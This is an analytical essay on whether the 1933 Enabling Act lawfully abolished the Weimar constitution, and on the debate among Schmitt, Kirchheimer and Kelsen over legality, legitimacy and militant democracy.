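# Legality, legitimacy and militant democracy: can a constitution prevent its own lawful abolition?

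## How the Weimar constitution was set aside by its own procedures

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it. Hitler had been chancellor for less than eight weeks. The Enabling Act, officially the "Law to Remedy the Distress of the People and the Reich", had five short articles. It gave the government this power for four years and allowed the laws it made to depart from the constitution. By the middle of July every party but Hitler's was illegal. The Act remained the basis of legislation until the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

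In 1933 the German government took care to follow the amendment procedure in the Weimar constitution of 1919, or to appear to. Constitutional lawyers and political theorists have argued ever since about whether the correct procedure for changing a democracy can also be used to abolish it, and whether a constitution can prevent this. One group of answers, known as militant democracy, restricts in advance the political rights of those who would use them to abolish democracy. Whether such restrictions would have helped depends largely on whether the Nazi takeover was lawful. If it was, the rules were at fault, but if it was a coup that only appeared to follow procedure, the Nazis might simply have broken stricter rules too.

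### Legality and legitimacy

An act of power is legal when it conforms to the legal rules in force. The jurist Schneider, who reconstructed the Enabling Act's passage from the cabinet minutes, writes in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953) that a statute is legal when its content agrees with the constitution and the legislature has passed it in the way the constitution prescribes. He adds that the Act has to be judged by Weimar law as most lawyers read it in March 1933, however unwise that reading looks now.

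Arguments about 1933 often shift between two senses of legitimacy. In the first, power is legitimate when people believe it is rightful, and historians can look for evidence of that belief in how officials, soldiers and citizens behave. In the second, power is legitimate when it really is rightful, which is a moral claim that evidence about belief cannot settle. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports in *The Enabling Act* that most German judges were convinced the process was legitimate and continued to see themselves as servants of the state who owed Hitler their support. His government therefore had a good deal of legitimacy in the first sense, but the judges' belief does not show whether it had any in the second.

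### The rules that mattered

Article 76 allowed the Reichstag to amend the constitution if two-thirds of its legal membership was present and two-thirds of those present voted in favour. The Reichsrat, which represented the state governments, also had to agree by two-thirds. The article exempted no subject from amendment. Gerhard Anschütz, the constitution's leading commentator, held that an amending law could decide anything, including whether Germany remained a republic, a democracy or a parliamentary state. Richard Thoma, another prominent constitutional lawyer, agreed. Carl Schmitt had argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy its identity, but few of his colleagues followed him. On the prevailing view, the content of the Enabling Act was legal, and only the way it was passed is open to challenge.

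Article 48 gave the president two further powers. He could compel a state to fulfil its duties to the Reich, by armed force if necessary, a power lawyers call federal execution. If public order was seriously disturbed, he could also take the measures needed to restore it, including by temporarily suspending seven articles on basic rights. The Reichstag could revoke such measures by a simple majority, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag, and a new election might not be held for sixty days.

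From 1930 these powers became an ordinary way of governing. Chancellors without a majority ruled through the president's emergency decrees, and historians call their governments presidential cabinets. According to Schneider, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and five in 1932, while President Paul von Hindenburg issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. Hindenburg also dissolved the Reichstag twice in 1932.

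Enabling acts were familiar as well. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lists eleven between 1914 and 1927. Two of them passed during the inflation of 1923 with the majorities needed to amend the constitution. The acts delegated power to deal with a war or an economic emergency. When Wilhelm Frick, Hitler's interior minister, brought his first proposal to cabinet on 15 March 1933, he copied the wording of the December 1923 act almost exactly. Five days later, the draft gave the government more power. It could now issue full statutes, where earlier governments had issued decrees, and these statutes could override the constitution. It also no longer needed the Reichstag's approval for the budget, public borrowing or treaties.

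### From the promise of legality to the one-party state

In September 1930 Hitler testified under oath at the treason trial of three army officers before Germany's highest court. He said his movement would seek power only by constitutional means. He also said that the constitution prescribed the methods but not the goal, and that once the Nazis had their majorities they would recast the state to fit their ideas. In 1942 he said he had chosen this tactic to avoid trouble with the army.

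In July 1932 the national government used Article 48 to depose the government of Prussia, the largest state. Hitler asked for an enabling act as early as that November, during failed talks about joining a government. Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition in which Nazi ministers were a minority. The new cabinet discussed how to obtain an enabling act that same afternoon. Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the conservative German National People's Party, said the Reichstag could pass one once the Communist Party had been suppressed. Hitler hesitated to suppress the party because he feared a general strike.

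Fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48, as a defence against "Communist acts of violence" (translation by German History in Documents and Images). The decree suspended the protections of personal liberty, speech, assembly, association, private communication, the home and property. The police could now hold political opponents without a specific charge, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes, and the national government could take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. Article 48 allowed only temporary suspensions, but the decree applied "until further notice", and no later government act withdrew or narrowed it.

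The election of 5 March gave the Nazis 288 of 647 seats and their conservative allies 52, enough for a majority but well short of two-thirds. In the same weeks the government put its own commissioners in charge of the states it did not yet control, including Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg. The Reichstag and the Reichsrat both approved the Enabling Act on 23 March, and it took effect the next day. A statute of 31 March cancelled the Communist seats. The police suppressed the Social Democratic Party in June, the interior minister cancelled its seats on 7 July, and a government law of 14 July made the Nazi Party the only legal party.

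### How lawful was the vote?

The clearest breach was the exclusion of the 81 Communist deputies elected on 5 March. The government arrested many of them and kept them all out of the session. Schneider has no doubt that this was illegal under Weimar law. Hans Frank, the Nazi lawyer who had called Hitler as a witness in 1930, later described it as absolutely unconstitutional and a purely revolutionary act.

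Some accounts make the breach look less serious by dating the loss of the Communist seats earlier. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste state that the Nazis annulled them three days after the election. This is hard to believe, at least as a legal act, because the cabinet minutes record Frick telling his colleagues on 15 March that he thought it better not to cancel the Communist mandates. Schneider finds no legal basis for cancelling them before the statute of 31 March, which the government issued under the Enabling Act, so the authority for excluding the Communists came from an Act that their exclusion had already helped to pass.

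Hermann Göring, the Reichstag's president, nevertheless left the Communists out of the membership when he announced the result. He also used the wrong number to calculate the two-thirds majority the Act needed.

| | Göring's count | Correct count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal membership | 566 | 647 | |
| Deputies who had to be present | 378 | 432 | 538 present |
| Votes needed in favour | 252 | 359 | 444 in favour |

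The Act also cleared both thresholds on the correct figures. The majority would have held even if all the Communists had been present and voted no, as a historical summary by the German parliament points out (Deutscher Bundestag, *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*).

That argument assumes that the other votes stay the same, but the exclusion changed how much those votes mattered. The Catholic Centre Party had 72 deputies in the chamber. Had they all voted no, 372 votes would have remained in favour, still more than the 359 required. Had the Communists also been present, the requirement would have risen to 413 and the Act would have failed. The exclusion therefore took away the Centre's power to defeat the Act on its own. Its leaders bargained from that position, whether or not they had done the sum.

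The opposition could also have lawfully boycotted the session. With the Communists shut out, a walkout by the Social Democrats and the small Bavarian People's Party would have left 425 deputies, seven short of a quorum. Frick had foreseen this and proposed a change to the Reichstag's rules of procedure, which the Reichstag adopted before the debate. Members absent without excuse would count as present, and Göring alone would decide whose absence was excused. Only the Social Democrats objected. The Centre accepted the change on the ground that some other body would decide whether it amounted to a constitutional amendment.

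Schneider considers the new rule a clear violation of Article 76, because presence there meant actual presence, and he dates the Reichstag's departure from the constitution to the rule's adoption. He also holds that the rule did not affect the Act's validity, because 538 deputies did attend. That count is correct, but the rule may have raised attendance, since a deputy who knew that his absence would count as attendance had little reason to stay away.

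### Threats, promises and the second chamber

Stormtroopers and SS men stood in the chamber during the session. Twenty-six of the 120 Social Democrats were missing. The museum says all of them were detained, whereas Schneider counts nine in custody and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste mention others who had gone into hiding. Hitler ended his speech by telling the deputies that his government was just as ready for them to refuse and thereby announce resistance.

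Schneider thinks this pressure did not make the vote void. The 94 Social Democrats faced at least as much of it as the parties of the centre and still voted no, so, on this view, members were still free to decide. That inference seems too quick to me. A threat can sway enough people without swaying everyone, and the Centre still had a party, church interests and colleagues in the civil service to protect.

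The Centre also relied on promises when it voted. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor and Centre deputy, recalled that Hitler and Frick agreed to confirm in writing that they would lift the Fire Decree's restrictions on civil liberties. The letter never came. Such deceit may excuse the deputies, but it does not invalidate their votes, because no parliament could function if its decisions lapsed whenever a member had voted for a bad reason.

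The claim of legality is weakest for the Reichsrat, which met that same evening and let the Act pass unanimously and without debate. By then the Nazis controlled every state government, and some delegates took their instructions from commissioners appointed by the national government. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in the Prussian case on 25 October 1932 that such commissioners could not represent a state in the Reichsrat, because they depended on the national government, which the chamber existed to check. Hindenburg nevertheless gave the commissioners Prussia's government votes by a decree of 6 February 1933. The deposed Prussian ministers went back to court the next day, but dropped the case after they resigned in late March.

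Twenty-three of the Reichsrat's 66 votes could have blocked the Act. Schneider identified 20 that commissioners controlled, 13 from Prussia and seven from Saxony. Commissioners had also moved into several other states, so they could plausibly have controlled another three votes, but he could not establish from his records whose instructions each delegate carried and left the question open.

### What the courts made of it afterwards

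Germany's highest court did not challenge the Enabling Act at the time. In 1947 a French military tribunal held that an unlawfully composed parliament had passed it. A court in Tübingen accepted this and had to explain why twelve years of statutes were still valid, so it treated them as customary law. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice declined to decide whether the Act met the Weimar constitution's requirements and relied instead on the doctrine that a successful revolution creates valid new law.

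That doctrine can uphold the Act only if we drop the claim that Weimar's own rules authorised it. Schneider also objects that it would validate any successful seizure of power, when a seizure is only a fact and becomes law only if the people concerned freely accept that things ought to be so. This objection moves the argument from legality to legitimacy.

On the evidence, the early steps of the takeover were legal, but the later ones increasingly only looked legal. Hindenburg had the power to appoint Hitler, and Article 76, as most lawyers read it, set no limit on what an amendment could contain. But in the procedure of 23 March, the government excluded elected deputies, the Reichstag adopted an unconstitutional quorum rule, and the Reichsrat included delegates who had no right to vote there. The Fire Decree, issued under the emergency powers of Article 48, had prepared much of this distortion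 of the amendment procedure by opening the way to the arrests and to the commissioners in most of the states.

The government also failed to keep to the Enabling Act after it passed. The Act protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions and left the president's rights untouched. Within seventeen months, one party held every seat in the Reichstag, the Reichsrat no longer existed, and Hitler had merged the presidency with his own office. When the Act was due to expire in 1943, he extended it by personal decree.

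The appearance of legality still influenced officials and judges. Arnold Brecht, who had spoken for the deposed Prussian government in the Reichsrat, thought they would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act, they saw no choice in their official capacity but to obey.

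## Carl Schmitt's argument that neutral legality can be captured

Carl Schmitt finished *Legality and Legitimacy* (English translation 2004), a short book on the weakness of the Weimar constitution, on 10 July 1932, more than six months before Hitler became chancellor. He argued that if a constitution permits any change made by the correct procedure, whoever holds power can lawfully stop anyone else from gaining it.

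Schmitt was a professor of constitutional law in Berlin and had been attacking parliamentary government for a decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that his defence of the Weimar constitution is at times hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian one. After 1933 he sided with the Nazis and defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings of political opponents. Scholars still disagree about whether his analysis of Weimar can be separated from those commitments, but most of its premises can be assessed without settling that dispute.

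The central argument has four:

1. In a parliamentary state, citizens owe obedience to statutes and not to persons.
2. A statute is whatever the majority enacts by the correct procedure.
3. Superior numbers alone give the majority no claim to obedience. The minority has to obey only because it keeps an equal chance of becoming the majority.
4. Statutes determine whether the minority keeps that chance.

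It follows that the majority decides whether the condition of its own authority still holds.

### Why a minority should obey

Schmitt sorted states by who makes the final decisions. Judges make them in a jurisdiction state, a ruler makes them in a governing state, and officials responding to circumstances make them in an administrative state. In the parliamentary legislative state, parliament lays down general rules in advance and everyone else applies them. Adair–Toteff (2022) explains in *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on "Legality" and "Legitimacy"* that legitimacy there belongs to the law, not to any individual or group, and officials give orders only "in the name of the law".

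A year earlier, Schmitt's *The Transition to the Total State* (1931) had described how such a state becomes possible. The absolute monarchies that emerged from the sixteenth century ended the civil wars over what was right, and a state based on parliamentary statutes could last only after they had established order. Schmitt therefore thought that statutes could govern only a society that had stopped fighting over fundamentals, but in Germany in 1932 several parties had their own paramilitary forces.

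Nineteenth-century liberals obeyed statutes because a statute was a general rule that representatives had arrived at through public argument, so citizens could presume it was reasonable. Schmitt thought that the lawyers of his day had dropped this idea and kept only the procedure. The clearest example was Anschütz's view that an amending law could decide anything. Citizens had also lost the old right to resist a tyrant, since in theory the people who had to obey the laws also made them.

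That leaves the question of why 49 people should obey 51. Adair–Toteff quotes Schmitt's view that majority voting is "sensible and tolerable" if the whole population is alike in some important respect. The outvoted can then accept the result as their own. Schmitt did not think Weimar's Catholics, socialists, communists and nationalists were alike enough. The only other justification he could find was the equal chance, meaning that the minority obeys today because it has the same opportunity to win tomorrow and be obeyed in turn. He regarded this as a principle of justice that even a constitution neutral about everything else could not give up.

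### Who decides whether the chance is equal?

Schmitt objected to reserving the equal chance for parties that would grant it to others, because somebody has to decide which parties those are. If the chance is open to everyone, a party that intends to abolish it can use it to win, but if it is open only to loyal parties, the government of the day judges its own competitors. Giving the decision to a court moves the problem to whoever appoints the judges and takes the last word away from parliament. Schmitt compared the majority to someone who comes in through the door of legality, locks it, and treats the people kicking at it from outside as criminals.

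Suppose a country elects a parliament of 100 seats by proportional representation and sets its electoral rules by ordinary statute. (The Weimar constitution prescribed proportional representation, so changing the system there required a two-thirds majority.) Party A wins 51 per cent of the vote and 51 seats. It passes a law, by 51 votes to 49, that gives 55 seats to the largest party and divides the other 45 among the rest. At the next election A falls to 40 per cent, while B wins 35 and C wins 25. A still gets a majority of 55 seats, although under the old rules B and C would have had 60 between them and could have replaced the government.

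B and C could respond by merging, which would make them the largest party. A therefore uses its 55 seats to introduce 100 single-member districts and draws the boundaries itself. It packs opposition voters into 40 districts, where A gets 22 per cent, and spreads the others across 60 districts, where A gets 52 per cent. If turnout is the same everywhere, A's national share is still 40 per cent (0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 22), but it wins 60 seats.

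| Election | Rules in force | A's votes | A's seats | A's seats under the original rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Proportional | 51% | 51 | 51 |
| Second | 55 seats for the largest party | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| Third | Districts drawn by A | 40% | 60 | 40 |

A followed the law in force at every stage. Everyone could vote, and the same published rules applied to every party. But the opposition, with 60 per cent of the vote, can lawfully change the rules only by winning under them.

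Defenders of the republic had recently done something similar on a smaller scale. In April 1932 the governing parties in Prussia expected to lose the coming state election, so in the last days of the old parliament they changed the procedure for choosing a prime minister to require an absolute majority. The election produced no such majority, and the old government stayed on as a caretaker. The change kept the Nazis out of office in the largest state for a time, but it also meant that the parties in power had altered the terms on which others could replace them. That October, Schmitt relied on the principle of the equal chance when he represented the national government in court against Prussia's deposed ministers.

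### The political premium

A government can gain an advantage without changing the rules. Schmitt used the term "political premium" for the extra power a government has merely because it holds office legally, and he identified three sources of it.

One is discretion over vague concepts. Laws allow the state to act against threats to "public safety and order" or in an "emergency", and the government is the first to decide what those words cover. In 1932 Otto Kirchheimer, a Social Democratic lawyer and former student of Schmitt's, described how this worked. The police stopped Communists from assembling and took down their placards because of the aims they attributed to the party, even where no one had broken a specific police order. He wrote that the courts tended to rule against the Communists and for the Nazis, although the same law supposedly applied to both.

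The government also benefits from a presumption of legality. When the lawfulness of an order is doubtful, officials treat it as valid until someone shows otherwise. The most consequential example was the Enabling Act, passed a few months after Schmitt wrote. There were serious doubts about whether it had been passed lawfully, but once it was in force, judges and civil servants who shared those doubts had to justify disobeying it, and hardly any did.

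The third source is immediate enforcement. Even when citizens can challenge an order in court, they usually have to comply in the meantime. Ten days after Schmitt finished his book, the national government deposed Prussia's ministers and put a commissioner in their place. The ministers sued, but the court did not rule until 25 October. By then the commissioner had been running the state and its police for three months, and the ministers' partial victory could not restore their control.

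Schmitt thought that in calm times the parties could estimate the size of this premium and tolerate it, because each expected a turn in office. In a crisis nobody could calculate it. A party that expected its opponents to use the premium against it would try to take office first, and the parties would compete to be the one legally in power when someone discarded the rules altogether. Adair-Toteff summarises the outcome as a state that no longer has an equal opponent, which leaves nobody with an equal chance.

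This part of the argument fits the events of 1933 better than the idea of a majority shutting its rivals out of power. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and they used the powers of office to pass the Enabling Act. Bisogni's *The "Psychology" of Rechtsstaat* treats the end of Weimar as a real case of a procedurally legal transition to autocracy. (A *Rechtsstaat* is a state governed by law.) The breaches of procedure on 23 March count against that description, but Schmitt's premium helps to explain why they had so little effect, since the government could act first and had the benefit of the doubt.

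### Three extraordinary lawgivers

Schmitt thought the equal chance was a problem for any parliamentary state, and that Weimar had a further problem of its own because its constitution set up three other lawgivers alongside the ordinary Reichstag majority. He gave each a Latin label naming the ground of its authority.

The lawgiver *ratione materiae*, "by reason of subject matter", was the two-thirds majority. The second main part of the constitution listed basic rights and protected institutions such as marriage, property and the civil service, and a simple majority could not amend it. Schmitt argued that this special protection contradicted the constitution's neutrality, because a constitution that allows the law to have any content has no reason to protect particular subjects. He also denied that the higher threshold solved the problem of the outvoted minority, because a two-thirds majority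 differs from a simple majority only in size. The threshold could even make the problem worse, since a party with 67 per cent of the seats could write its preferences into the constitution and a later majority of 60 per cent could not remove them.

Schmitt called the voters the lawgiver *ratione supremitatis*, "by reason of supremacy". Article 73 provided for referendums, and one-tenth of the electorate could propose a bill. The constitution therefore had two ways of making a statute, based on different ideas. Parliament was supposed to decide by discussion, whereas voters could only accept or reject a text someone else had written. If the people were sovereign, it was hard to say why parliament's decision should ever prevail over theirs.

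The president was the lawgiver *ratione necessitatis*, "by reason of necessity". By 1932 courts and most lawyers accepted that his decrees under Article 48 could have the force of statutes. Schmitt argued that this made the president stronger than the Reichstag. When parliament passes a general rule, officials apply it afterwards, and a citizen can challenge their application in court. The president could make a rule and carry it out in a single act, which left much less for a court to review. He could also suspend basic rights, which no ordinary statute could do.

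These lawgivers appealed respectively to protected values, the will of the people and the needs of the moment. The constitution set some rules for how they related to one another. For example, the Reichstag could revoke a presidential decree. But Schmitt thought that no common principle stood behind these rules, so legality alone could not settle whose law counted in a serious conflict. In practice, whoever could act fastest had the advantage, and by 1932 that was the president, whose decrees far outnumbered the Reichstag's laws.

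### Plebiscitary legitimacy

With parliament's claim weakened, Schmitt thought that people still accepted one kind of justification, which he called plebiscitary legitimacy. It is the authority that a leader or a decision gains when the people approve directly by vote, as they do in a referendum or the election of a president. This is legitimacy mainly in the sense of what people believe, but Schmitt moved from there to the claim that power resting on it was rightful. (The sociologist Max Weber had counted belief in legality itself as a source of legitimate authority, so the contrast between the two was not obvious.)

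Schmitt admitted that plebiscites are seriously limited because the people can answer yes or no but cannot deliberate or draft a law. Somebody has to choose the question and when to ask it, so the system needs a government that people trust not to abuse this power. He did not explain what would stop a government that did abuse it. Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, examines Schmitt's related proposal that the president should guard the constitution in place of the courts. He concludes that the proposal does not adequately protect individuals and minorities, and that the theory of popular sovereignty behind it has anti-democratic implications.

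Schmitt ended the book by asking Germans to choose between a neutral procedure and the substantive core of their constitution, and he sided with the core. Some readers later saw him as a forerunner of militant democracy because of that choice.

### Kirchheimer's replies

Schmitt took the title *Legality and Legitimacy* from an essay Kirchheimer had published earlier in 1932. Kirchheimer had written his doctorate under Schmitt. Later writers described the two men as friends and Kirchheimer as the founder of a left-wing school of Schmitt's followers, but Buchstein (2024), in *Enduring Enmity*, calls this description a politically motivated legend. Schmitt did cite the essay to support the claim that parliamentary democracy now consisted only in its legality. According to Adair–Toteff, who follows Buchstein here, Kirchheimer had been writing about one particular law, and Schmitt turned his remark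 into a general theory.

In his essay, Kirchheimer located the danger in the executive. He argued that legality had protected citizens because different people made and enforced the laws. Under Article 48, ministers and civil servants could do both, and they decided how long an emergency lasted. They now judged people by whether they belonged to the right side rather than by whether they had broken a rule. Kirchheimer called this the replacement of legality by legitimacy, and he objected that such a power is the only judge of its own legitimacy.

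One of Kirchheimer's examples is a remark by Heinrich Brüning, then chancellor, that a party which comes to power legally and then breaks the legal barriers is not acting legally. Brüning was talking about Hitler, and events soon proved him right. Kirchheimer nevertheless thought that nothing expressed the shift from legality to legitimacy so well, because Brüning was judging a party by what it intended to do later and not by whether its present conduct was lawful. Later defenders of militant democracy judge parties in the same way, which makes the example awkward for them.

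Kirchheimer answered Schmitt's book directly in 1933 in *Remarks on Carl Schmitt's Legality and Legitimacy*, written with Nathan Leites, then a student in Berlin. Kirchheimer rejected the claim that majority rule makes sense only among people who are alike. Like the jurist Hans Kelsen, he thought that majority rule secures the greatest possible freedom when people disagree and does not depend on their becoming similar. He also argued that divided democracies can cope with crises, as many had done, including Germany between 1925 and 1929.

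Kirchheimer's main objection concerned the equal chance. Adair-Toteff reports that he accused Schmitt of sliding between two meanings of the term. The formal equal chance means that every citizen can vote and campaign under the same rules. The material equal chance means that every party has the same real prospect of winning. A democracy can guarantee the first by law but not the second, which depends on money, alliances and what voters want. Kirchheimer accepted that property made the competition less equal, but he called full realisation of the equal chance utopian and did not think democracy lost its justification by falling short of it.

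The distinction is a good reply to the suggestion that 49 per cent of the voters have no chance simply because they lost. It is a weaker reply to the example above, where party A respects the formal equal chance at every election and still keeps power with 40 per cent of the vote. To object to A's conduct, Kirchheimer would have to say how far the rules can favour one side before they stop being fair, even if the same rules apply to everyone.

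Kirchheimer also pointed out that Schmitt had made too much of the 51 per cent majority, because Article 76 required two-thirds to change the constitution. The two-thirds rule meant that the Nazis needed the Centre Party's votes in March 1933, but it only made abolition more difficult. On the prevailing reading of the article, a party or coalition that reached the threshold could change or abolish any part of the constitution.

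Kirchheimer saw that Schmitt's preferred alternative, an authoritarian president, was open to Schmitt's own criticism. Under such a president the minority still has to submit, and now the majority does too. Kirchheimer also asked who would keep the president in check.

### McCormick and the question of inherent weakness

In the title of his introduction to the English translation, the political theorist John McCormick asks whether Schmitt was identifying the paradoxes of constitutional democracy or exploiting them. He contests the claim that parliamentary government, constitutionalism and the rule of law are inherently weak.

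Schmitt treated Weimar, a badly damaged parliamentary state, as though it showed what every parliamentary state would become. Its president could legislate by decree and dissolve parliament, parties hostile to the republic could block any government in the Reichstag, and many judges were more lenient towards the right than the left. These conditions can explain much of the collapse, and other parliamentary democracies did not share all of them. Schmitt's argument still identifies a danger that any constitution faces, but the size of the danger depends on how the constitution distributes power and how officials behave.

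### How much of the argument holds

The third premise is too strong as Schmitt stated it. No opposition has ever had exactly the same chance as the government, so if obedience depended on perfect equality, no minority would ever have had a duty to obey. A more plausible version requires only a real chance, which is a matter of degree. Even party A in the example, which holds its 60 districts by 52 to 48, would lose all of them in a uniform swing of just over two points. But the weaker premise still leaves a serious problem, because a government can reduce its opponents' chances in small steps, and neither Schmitt nor Kirchheimer said at what point the minority stops owing obedience.

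Schmitt's fourth premise leads to capture only if a single majority controls all the relevant decisions. Many constitutions divide those decisions. A court may be able to strike down an electoral law, states may have their own police and elections, and a second chamber may change hands at a different time. Schmitt could reply that someone still has to appoint the judges, and logically he would be right. But if judges serve long terms and amendments need the consent of two chambers, a party has to win several elections before it controls everything. Meanwhile, its opponents keep some offices, some public money and a way of reaching voters.

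In Weimar Germany, federalism and judicial review did limit the premium on holding power legally, but the president overcame both limits by emergency decree. Prussia, the largest state, kept its police out of the national government's hands until July 1932, when one decree ended that control. In October the constitutional court ruled that the national government's commissioners could not represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, but the president got around the ruling with another decree.

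Courts can also reduce each part of the premium by deciding for themselves what "public safety" means, requiring the government to justify its orders, and suspending enforcement until they have ruled. German administrative law now automatically suspends many orders while a challenge is pending. Urgent police orders are an exception, however, and the premium is most valuable in an emergency.

Schmitt's conclusion in favour of the president is the weakest part of the book, because the president held a larger premium than any parliamentary majority and faced fewer checks. Hindenburg also had the plebiscitary legitimacy that Schmitt valued, having won a direct election against Hitler in April 1932 with the support of the Social Democrats and the Centre. Ten months later he appointed Hitler chancellor and signed the Reichstag Fire Decree.

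## Hans Kelsen's case for a democracy that does not ban its enemies

Hans Kelsen saw the same danger in a neutral procedure as Schmitt did, but drew the opposite conclusion. Kelsen was an Austrian jurist who had helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, and he was a professor in Cologne when the Nazis came to power. He held that a democracy may punish violence, and may protect minorities through courts and special majorities, but may not exclude anyone from political competition for wanting to abolish democracy.

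### Why Article 76 had no exceptions

Most Weimar lawyers reached a similar position from the text of Article 76. The introductory essays in Jacobson and Schlink's anthology *Weimar* (2000) describe Anschütz's method as statutory positivism, which looks for the law in the wording and history of enacted texts. Anschütz therefore rejected Schmitt's limits on amendment as having no basis in the text. For the same reason, he objected when a colleague wanted to bind parliament to a principle of equality that the constitution did not state.

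Richard Thoma also had a democratic reason, that a people free to govern itself must be free to change the terms on which it does so. He called this idea "daring, perhaps, but sublime in its logical consistency". He expected a two-thirds majority to face limits in practice, because minority parties could demand parliamentary inquiries, voters could propose laws, and politicians had to reckon with public opinion. Thoma considered the constitution's defences strong enough that judges did not need the power to strike down statutes.

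All these restraints depended on parties and voters who wanted the system to work, and by 1932 too few did. Thoma had seen the threat, writing in 1930 that a fascist rebellion was growing in public and arming in secret. The theory he shared with Anschütz did not determine how either man behaved later. Anschütz asked to retire on 31 March 1933 because he could not teach Nazi constitutional law, while Thoma kept his chair and praised Hitler in print in 1937.

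### From freedom to majority rule

Kelsen gave the position a philosophical basis in *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929), starting from freedom. He argued that nobody likes to obey another person's will, but people cannot live together without binding rules, so the most they can ask is to obey rules they have made themselves. Only unanimity would achieve this fully, and only at the founding, because afterwards a single objector could block changes and hold everyone else to rules they no longer wanted.

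Kelsen favoured a simple majority because it leaves as few people as possible at odds with the law. Suppose that changing the law takes *k* votes out of 100. A new law can then pass against as many as 100 − *k* opponents, and an old law can survive against as many as *k* − 1 people who want to change it. If *k* is 51, at most 50 people live under a law they reject. If *k* is 67, the maximum rises to 66, and under unanimity it is 99. Kelsen did not think that equality alone could justify majority rule, because counting votes only shows which side is stronger.

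This explains how to decide, but not why everyone should take part. Kelsen justified universal participation by relativism, the view that human beings cannot know absolute values. He thought that if someone did know the absolute good, everyone else ought simply to obey. Since nobody can demonstrate such knowledge, nobody can prove that an opponent's political aims are wrong, and a democracy has to give every conviction the same chance to compete. Coercion needs the agreement of at least a majority, and because the minority may be right, it must be able to become the majority at any time.

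One objection is that relativism also undermines tolerance, because if no value is absolute, neither is the value of hearing every side. Kelsen did not claim otherwise, and in another 1929 essay he described his support for democracy as a subjective value judgment rather than a scholarly finding. His argument therefore cannot convert fascists and can only show people who already value freedom, and who doubt that anyone has the final truth about politics, what those beliefs commit them to.

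Even relativists could disagree about whether a democracy should tolerate its enemies. According to Baume and Ragazzoni's *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026), Gustav Radbruch, the other leading relativist of the period, decided in 1934 that a democracy need not tolerate opinions that claim to be absolute and disregard the rules of democratic competition. Kelsen never made that exception, even after 1945. He had ended his 1929 essay with the trial of Jesus, in which Pilate asks what truth is and, not knowing, lets the crowd decide, and the crowd frees Barabbas, a thief. Kelsen granted that believers could use this as an argument against democracy, provided they were as sure of their political truth as the son of God was of his.

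### Protecting the minority

Kelsen wanted laws that encroached on certain national, religious, economic and intellectual interests to need more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, so that the government would have to win over part of the opposition. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, since a higher threshold lets a minority keep a law that most people reject. The two arguments are consistent only if the higher threshold mainly blocks new interference with people's lives, because in those cases requiring something closer to unanimity does bring the law closer to freedom.

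Kelsen also expected ordinary politics to restrain the majority. A minority with no influence would eventually stop taking part, and without a minority the majority would be one only in name, so both sides had a reason to compromise. Baume and Ragazzoni find this too optimistic. A linguistic or religious minority may have no prospect of ever winning, which gives the majority little reason to bargain, and in some conflicts the two sides share no interest on which to base a compromise. The Nazis are a harder case still, because they wanted no opposition at all.

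### The 1932 essay

Kelsen published "Defence of Democracy" in 1932, the same year as Schmitt's book. He conceded that democracy defends itself less than any other form of government and must give even a movement that aims to destroy it the same opportunities as any other. He still concluded that a democracy which maintains itself against the will of the majority has ceased to be one, and that democrats must not resort to dictatorship to save it. He wrote that one must "remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking", and hope that the idea of freedom will return.

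This argument applies only when the majority has turned against democracy, which was not quite the situation in Germany. The Nazis' best result in a free election was 37 per cent, in July 1932. Together with the Communists they had just over half the vote, but the two parties had incompatible aims. Banning the Nazis would not have defied a majority that supported them, so Kelsen's objection to a ban has to rest on his relativism, under which the state may not disqualify a party for its opinions.

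In *What Is Justice?* (1953), Kelsen wrote that a democracy must not suppress the peaceful expression of antidemocratic ideas but may forbid the use of force. By that test, the German government was entitled to ban the stormtroopers, as it did in April 1932, though the next government lifted the ban in June. Kelsen's theory did not oblige Hindenburg to appoint the leader of a party with a third of the vote as chancellor, and the arrest of elected Communist deputies clearly violated its principles.

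Kelsen admitted that spreading ideas can gradually become preparation for a coup. He offered no method for telling the two apart, saying only that democracy depends on finding the line and must accept the danger of drawing it. Baume and Ragazzoni think the distinction between speech and action is untenable, partly because speech can do as much harm as action. But criminal courts regularly decide when talk has become incitement or conspiracy, and Kelsen needs a workable line, even if judges sometimes misplace it.

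### A court or the president?

A state that is neutral between parties still needs someone to enforce its rules, and Kelsen wanted a court to do it. The Austrian constitution of 1920 provided for a constitutional court that could annul statutes, and Kelsen served as one of its judges until 1930. He called annulment "negative legislation" because the court removes laws but does not write them. He also proposed letting a minority in parliament bring cases, so that outvoted deputies could still ask the court to strike down an unconstitutional statute.

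In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt argued that courts were unsuited to guarding the constitution. Judges, he said, apply clear rules to particular facts, but constitutional disputes are often about what an unclear rule means. Whoever settles such a dispute makes a political decision, and he thought giving that power to judges would politicise the courts without restraining politics. He assigned the task to the president, who was elected by the whole people for seven years and, in his view, stood above the parties.

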